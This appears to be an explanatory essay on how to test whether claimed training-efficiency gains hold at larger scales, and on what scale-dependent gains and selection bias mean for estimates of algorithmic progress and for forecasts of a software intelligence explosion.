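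AlgoPerf barely tests the effect of scale. Each workload has one model size and one target, and all official runs use the same type of machine. The basic time limit for the language model is just under nine hours on four A100 processors. Even at maximum speed, the processors could perform only about 4 × 10^19 FLOPs in that time, less than a ten-thousandth of what was used to train Gopher. Dahl and colleagues acknowledge that directly measuring much larger and smaller scales would be the best test, and that rankings could change with batch size. The computing time required is a serious obstacle, since scoring the first competition alone took about 49,000 hours on machines with eight graphics processors.

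Easier targets give some indication of what happens at smaller budgets. When Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues made every target 12% easier, Muon rose from sixth place to first. But the times to reach the easier targets come from partway through longer runs, so they may partly reflect unfinished learning-rate decay.

### How to test a claimed gain

A test of whether a gain lasts can borrow AlgoPerf's strict tuning rules but needs several model sizes:

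1. Rerun both methods at the original budget, with learning-rate schedules that finish when the budget runs out.
2. Give both methods the same number of tuning trials. Then double and halve their main settings, and keep tuning if the loss falls.
3. Repeat the comparison at two or more larger budgets that span at least a factor of 100. Increase model size and data together, and check the settings again at each size.
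4. For one model size, also compare much longer runs.
5. Convert each gap in loss into a compute-equivalent gain, and estimate the error from repeated runs.
6. At the largest budget, train the baseline with the extra compute that the estimated gain implies, and check that it matches the new method.
7. Multiply the gain by the new method's relative throughput to get the gain in time.

*SNOO* (2025) does the conversion by fitting a separate scaling law to each method. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* found that separate fits for each optimizer were unreliable, so it is safer to fit only the baseline's curve and compare it with the new method's measured losses. The shared formula with two efficiency factors is more stable, but it can't by itself establish that a gain is constant, because it assumes a constant gain when model size and data grow in the best proportion.

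Suppose a paper claims that an optimizer, X, has a 1.5x efficiency gain over AdamW on a model with 100 million parameters and 2 billion training tokens. The reported losses are 3.320 for AdamW and 3.224 for X. With an irreducible loss of 1.69 and an exponent of 0.15, that gap corresponds to a 1.5x gain.

The AdamW loss comes from partway through a longer run. A run that completes its learning-rate decay reaches a loss of 3.300, which reduces the gain to 1.38x. A higher learning rate lowers AdamW's loss to 3.280 and the gain to 1.27x. Retuning X brings no improvement. These corrections remove almost half of the claimed saving without any increase in the training budget.

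The testers then train larger models at 20 tokens per parameter, first with X's original settings and then with retuned ones.

| Compute (FLOPs) | AdamW loss | X loss, original settings | Gain | X loss, retuned | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10^18 | 3.280 | 3.224 | 1.27x | 3.224 | 1.27x |
| 1.2 × 10^19 | 2.816 | 2.790 | 1.17x | 2.777 | 1.26x |
| 1.2 × 10^20 | 2.487 | 2.477 | 1.09x | 2.461 | 1.25x |

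With the original settings, X seems to be losing its advantage over AdamW. Retuning X restores most of that advantage, while AdamW's settings need no further change. Even after retuning, the gap in loss between the two shrinks by more than half, from 0.056 to 0.026, but the efficiency gain hardly changes.

The remaining checks give similar results. On the smallest model with eight times as much data, AdamW needs 1.3 times as many tokens to match X. At the largest budget, an AdamW run with 1.25 times the compute reaches a loss of 2.462, almost the same as X's. If X processes 92% as many tokens per second as AdamW, the speedup in training time is 1.15x.

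The gain at much larger budgets is still hard to predict. If each gap is uncertain by 0.005 after repeated runs, the gain is between 1.24x and 1.30x at the smallest budget and between 1.19x and 1.30x at the largest. If we extend the steepest decline and the steepest rise within those ranges to 10^24 FLOPs, the gain there could be anywhere from almost nothing to 1.4x.

Published results leave similar room for doubt. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) extracts exponents of 0.049 to 0.051 from the results of Qiu and colleagues and concludes that the optimizers differ by a constant speedup. But if AdamW's exponent were 0.049 and Muon's 0.051, Muon's speedup over AdamW would grow by about a third with every thousandfold increase in compute.

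## What this means for estimates of algorithmic progress

Estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from about 1.3x to 10x a year, and most are calculated as if a method's gain were the same at every budget. If gains grow with the budget, as the Transformer's gain over the LSTM seems to, part of the measured progress comes from buying more compute rather than inventing new methods. This matters most for forecasts of what would happen if AI systems took over AI research, because those systems could probably invent methods much faster than anyone could build data centres.

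### A fixed target from 2012

The simplest way to measure progress is to pick an old result and track how much compute people need to reproduce it. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) does this with AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012 whose top five guesses included the correct label for 79.1% of ImageNet images. Hernandez and Brown trained later classifiers, mostly from public code, and recorded how much compute each one used to reach that accuracy. By 2019, EfficientNet-b0 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, because it took 22 times fewer passes through the data and half as much calculation per pass. The required compute had halved every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7x a year.

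The 44x figure depends on when the runs stopped. AlexNet trained for 90 passes but had 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62, and if its inventors had stopped there, the gain would have been 30x. The learning-rate schedule mattered even more. With the usual schedule, which cut the rate tenfold after 30 passes, many later models reached the target at exactly 31. A smoother schedule often made them look 2 to 4 times more efficient, with no meaningful difference in final accuracy. Hernandez and Brown did little other tuning for this target, so runs planned to finish at AlexNet's accuracy might have raised the gain above 44x.

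A low accuracy target can also miss methods that help only at higher accuracy. VGG-11, a classifier from 2014, needed more compute than AlexNet to reach any accuracy that both achieved, but it eventually reached a higher one. At AlexNet's accuracy, it counts as a step backwards. Hernandez and Brown therefore tried a harder target, the 92.9% accuracy of the later ResNet-50, and found that the required compute had halved every 17 months, so the rate for image classifiers hardly depended on which of the two targets they used. They still thought that 44x might be far too low, since it leaves out the compute that older methods would have needed to match AlexNet.

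### A trend fitted to published models

Language models have no equally convenient target, because the early ones were so much worse than current ones. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper led by Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI, fits a formula to 231 published models instead. In simplified form, it is

L = A/(N·e^(a·t))^α + B/(D·e^(b·t))^β

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and t the time in years. The rates a and b describe how quickly newer models get more out of each parameter and each token. Since compute is about 6ND, the compute needed for a given loss falls at the rate a + b. The fit implies that it halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The conference version gives a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months, equivalent to anything from 64x to 1.5x a year.

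The often-quoted gain of 22,000x comes from extending the central trend of about 3x a year from 2014 to 2023. Nobody observed a saving that large, and according to the paper, its dataset contains no direct example of even a 10,000x gain. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated a total of 3,360x over eleven years instead of nine, or 2.1x a year. At the first estimate's rate, eleven years would give roughly 200,000x, so the two estimates are further apart than their totals suggest.

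The formula assumes that progress multiplies the value of parameters and data equally at every budget. Ho and his coauthors also tried versions in which the exponents α and β changed over time, which predicted held-out models almost as well. The published results therefore can't show whether gains stayed constant or grew with compute. The paper's estimate for the Transformer has the same limitation, because it assumes that the Transformer lowers the loss by a fixed percentage. That assumption makes the gain nearly constant (6.6x at 10^22 FLOPs and 7.2x at 10^25). Extrapolating from the small LSTM experiments instead gives a gain of hundreds of times at 10^22 FLOPs.

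### How scale-dependent gains distort both methods

Suppose a new method is 16x more efficient than the old one, in a field where the largest training budget grows tenfold every two years. Over the next six years, there are two scenarios. In the first, the gain doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, and nobody invents anything else. In the second, the gain halves with every tenfold increase, but researchers add three more inventions, each of which gives a 2x gain at any budget.

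| Scenario after six years | Gain at the original budget | Gain at the new largest budget |
|---|---|---|
| Gain grows, no further inventions | 16x | 128x |
| Gain shrinks, three further inventions | 128x | 16x |

Measuring progress against a fixed target near the original budget would show no progress in the first scenario and 8x in the second. This would count the inventions correctly but misstate the gain available to the largest developers by a factor of eight. A trend based on the largest runs would show 8x in the first scenario, even though nobody had invented anything, and no progress in the second.

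The fit to published models falls between these two approaches. It includes small and large models from the same year, so it can in principle separate the effect of new methods from that of larger budgets. But newer models tend to be larger, and the paper lists this correlation as a limitation.

### Selection bias

Even if every gain were constant, the fit could be wrong because developers choose their budgets. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that the formula treats the quality of algorithms as the same for all developers in a given year. If developers with better algorithms also collect more data, their models have a lower loss for both reasons, but the fit attributes the whole difference to data. It then overestimates the value of data and underestimates how much algorithms contributed to the improvement over time.

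The bias can also go the other way. A developer with better algorithms may lead the market without much data, while a competitor with worse ones tries to compensate with a huge dataset. The fit then underestimates the value of data and overestimates algorithmic progress. In simulations with a true rate of 45% a year, Whitfill estimated 16.5% when data and algorithm quality had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. The size of the error depends on how much algorithms differ between developers, which he had to assume.

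To gauge the real bias roughly, Whitfill compares two estimates of the exponent for data, which is about 0.37 in controlled experiments but about 0.04 in the fit to published models. The estimated rate of progress is a ratio with this exponent in the denominator, so he suggests that the estimate might be nine times too high. Compute requirements would then halve every six years instead of every eight months.

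That correction is probably too large. The preferred fit leaves out the irreducible loss, and this omission lowers the exponent even without selection bias. In the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, the exponent for data is 0.28, but 1% more data reduces the total loss of a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens by only 0.06%. Leaving out the irreducible loss also shrinks the coefficient for time, so the ratio of the two may change much less. The 2024 paper reports that including an irreducible loss made little difference to its halving times. Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first pass and notes that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons.

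### The choice of reference method

When gains depend on scale, the rate of progress also depends on the old method used as the reference. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that differ only in their training compute. The models become about 63% more efficient each year when measured against LSTMs, but don't improve when measured against dense Transformers.

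The 63% comes from growing budgets. In their extrapolation, the Transformer's gain over the LSTM rises with roughly the cube root of compute. The compute used for notable models grew by about 4.1x a year, so the gain grew by about 1.6x a year. The zero comes from their assumption that a mixture-of-experts model has a constant 2x gain over a dense one. If that gain instead rises from 2.9x to 7.2x between 10^18 and 10^22 FLOPs, as Tian and colleagues' formula implies, the same models would improve by about 15% a year against dense Transformers.

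All three rates could be correct, but they are useful for different questions. A historian might want to know how much compute an LSTM would need to match a current model. A fast rate against LSTMs is little help to a developer forecasting next year's progress, who needs a rate measured against the methods already in use. Gundlach and colleagues point out that progress against a fixed old method could continue indefinitely without any improvement over current models at the same budget.

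### Progress on benchmarks

Loss on a fixed text collection also misses much of what recent models can do. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. A model gets 50% on a benchmark if its capability C equals the benchmark's difficulty, and its score follows an S-shaped curve on either side. They then related capability to training compute F:

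C = k·ln F + b

The slope k is how much capability rises with more compute when the recipe is unchanged, and b is the quality of the recipe. Models in each family of Meta's Llama models share a recipe but differ in compute, so k can be measured within a family. It averaged 0.168 across three families. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

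This result is very sensitive to the slope k. The Llama 2 family has a slope of 0.20, which gives a rate of 4x a year, and Llama 3.1 has a slope of 0.12, which gives 20x. Including the uncertainty within each family, the range is 1x to 50x. A direct search for newer models that matched older ones with less compute gave a median of 10x, but individual estimates ranged from 2x to 400x. Such comparisons can be very misleading over short periods. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar capability and about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, efficiency would increase more than 200-million-fold in a year.

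Ho and colleagues assume that new recipes raise b but don't change k, which makes every gain scale-invariant. They acknowledge that a recipe with a higher k would produce a larger gain at larger budgets, but they had too little data to test this. Their slopes don't support the idea that gains grow with budget, since the newest Llama family has the lowest slope. But each family has only four models, and the researchers themselves distrust the Llama 3.1 estimate.

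### Better data or better models

Most of these estimates can't separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better data. In September 2026, two researchers published an experiment that does so for small models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a representative public training recipe (architecture, optimizer and settings) and a representative public text collection. They trained models using combinations of the two, with up to 10^19 FLOPs, and compared the models' average scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

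At the largest budget, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data gave a gain of 12.0x, while switching recipes gave 3.7x. Updating both gave 1.57x a year, or about 15x in total. Multiplying the two separate gains gives 44x, almost three times as much. Gundlach and colleagues had found a similar discrepancy when they multiplied the gains of individual model components.

The researchers warn that their runs were extremely small and that the balance could differ in larger ones. Some recipe changes help mainly in large models or with long passages, and others prevent failures that occur only in large runs. But better data may help large models less, as experiments by Mohri and colleagues on unfiltered web text suggest. If both trends hold, the experiment overestimates the gain from data and underestimates the gain from recipes at the largest budgets.

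The results also depend on the choice of tests, since different data would probably do best on coding or mathematics benchmarks. The experiment left out synthetic text and examples written by paid experts. The researchers tuned mainly the learning rate, so some recipes may have done worse than they would have with more tuning.

### Estimates from 2026

In a 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho puts the current rate of algorithmic progress at around 10x a year, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2x and 50x. The estimate is his own, not Epoch AI's. Unlike his 2024 estimate of 3x a year, it includes everything developers do after pretraining. Both estimates include gains from better data.

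Ho is uneasy about how large these numbers are. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at 10x a year DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, even though their architectures are fairly similar. He suggests that better data and scale-dependent gains explain much of the difference. Some of the data gain comes from distillation and synthetic text, and estimates usually leave out the teacher model's compute. Scale-dependent gains can't be the whole explanation, because he sees clear improvement over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

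In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) gives a much lower figure for a narrower category. He starts from a well-tuned Transformer that follows the Chinchilla rule, and excludes gains from data, hardware-specific software and methods that make long passages practical. He estimates that the remaining gains total less than 10x since 2018, or about 30% a year. He attributes roughly 3x to mixture-of-experts models, 1.5x to the components that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and 2x to everything they left out. He regards the halving time of eight months as mostly an artefact of the method, which repeatedly counted the one-time switch to Transformers as new progress as budgets grew.

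Byrnes says he is far from an expert, and commenters on his essay challenged the estimate. One listed more than a dozen methods in recent models that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested, and credited Muon alone with a gain of about 2x, which is more than it achieved over a well-tuned AdamW in controlled tests. The same commenter noted that smaller models in the 2021 Gopher series matched the HellaSwag scores of two public model families from 2023 while using about a tenth of the compute. Byrnes replied that Gopher's much larger collection of books might explain this. Whatever the cause, such a large difference between developers makes Whitfill's objection harder to dismiss.

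AI companies have published little evidence of their own. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the rate of algorithmic progress was about 4x a year. Byrnes suspects this figure counts some progress twice. If a company buys more chips and its engineers then work out how to use them as efficiently as before, that improvement is already part of the growth in compute. Anthropic's safety policy also includes an estimate of 3x a year for improvements after pretraining, which the company calls informal.

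| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Treatment of scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7x | One fixed, low target |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, 2014–2023 | About 3x | Assumes constant gains |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.1x | Gains grow with budget |
| Ho and colleagues | Benchmark scores | 6x (1x–50x) | Assumes constant gains |
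| Experiment with yearly recipes and data | Pretraining, 2019–2025 | 1.57x | Budgets up to 10^19 FLOPs |
| Epoch AI (Ho's guess) | Pretraining and later training | 10x (2x–50x) | Not separated |
| Byrnes | Changes to a well-tuned Transformer | Up to 1.3x | Excludes the two scale-dependent changes |

The low estimates mostly cover small budgets or a narrow set of changes, while the high ones cover leading models and include at least some gains from work after pretraining, so they may conflict less than they seem to. But the table also shows why a forecaster can't assume that progress would continue at 10x a year if budgets stopped growing.

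### Would compute hold back automated research?

Some forecasters expect a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI and each improvement speeds up the next, without additional hardware. The standard model of this process depends on the returns to research, r, defined so that doubling the total research effort to date makes training 2^r times as efficient.

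In the simplest version, doubling efficiency doubles the amount of research the AI systems can do per month. With r = 2, each doubling of efficiency requires the accumulated research effort to grow 1.41-fold and takes about 29% less time than the one before. With r = 0.5, the accumulated effort has to grow fourfold, and each doubling takes twice as long as the last. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below. Published estimates of r lie on both sides of 1.

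These estimates come from a period when training budgets were growing quickly. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the possibility that algorithms would have improved only half as fast with constant training compute. That would halve r, for example from 1.4 to 0.7, and each doubling would then take 35% longer than the last instead of 18% less time. Forethought otherwise argues that an intelligence explosion is possible, but it concludes that this could "very plausibly" prevent one.

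Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that even a half may be too high for small budgets. They estimate that algorithms improved by only about 20x at 10^16 FLOPs, compared with 3,360x at their 2023 frontier. On a logarithmic scale, that is a little over a third as much progress. They conclude that shortages of chips or energy, or legal limits on compute, could substantially slow algorithmic progress too.

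However, a constant budget can be a large one. If a developer in 2017 had had the compute of 2023, switching from LSTMs to Transformers would have brought the full large-budget gain at once. Automated researchers would start with the largest data centres in existence, so a new method that works especially well at that scale would help them immediately. But they couldn't keep getting larger gains from the same method by enlarging the budget, so they would have to find a new method for each further gain.

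Finding new methods may itself take a lot of compute. A method that only helps at large budgets can look useless in a small test, as the Chinchilla rule would have at 10^19 FLOPs. Conversely, Ho quotes Alex Paino, who worked on the pretraining of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". If researchers need large runs to tell which methods work at scale, even a company with thousands of automated researchers would be limited by the compute available for those runs.

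Researchers can sometimes extrapolate from small runs. The compute for one run of 10^24 FLOPs is enough for a million runs of 10^18, which would let them tune each method carefully and fit its scaling curve. The difference between LSTMs and Transformers was visible below 10^18 FLOPs, and Tian and colleagues' formula predicted the gain of a much larger mixture-of-experts model fairly well. Extrapolation works less well for small differences in the exponent, and it can fail completely when a method works only with a capable model. Ho suspects that reasoning training would have been a waste of time on a model like GPT-2.

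Another reply is that better data could drive the explosion instead. Ho suggests that automated researchers might make rapid progress by building better problems for reinforcement learning, although gains from data could depend on scale too. The team that ran the 2026 experiment thinks its results are compatible with automation speeding up work on data, since a system could test many text collections by training models on them.

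Forethought expects data to become harder to improve once it has to surpass the work of the best human experts. So far, developers have mainly filtered existing text or paid experts to write more, and neither method can raise the quality of data far beyond that level. But Forethought argues that this would slow every doubling of efficiency by a similar proportion. If each doubling took 50% longer than expected, it could still take less time than the one before. Lower returns to research are more serious, because the returns determine whether successive doublings take less time or more.

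Ho also notes an effect in the opposite direction. Many calculations of r assume progress of 3x a year, and assuming 10x instead would multiply r by about 2.1 (the ratio of the logarithms). If half of that faster progress depended on growing budgets, the two corrections would nearly cancel, and r would stay close to the original estimates and close to 1.

Ho now considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than before, but he still puts the chance of a 100,000x gain within a year at about 15%. To narrow the uncertainty, he suggests testing individual methods at larger budgets and studying what happens to progress when researchers run short of compute.
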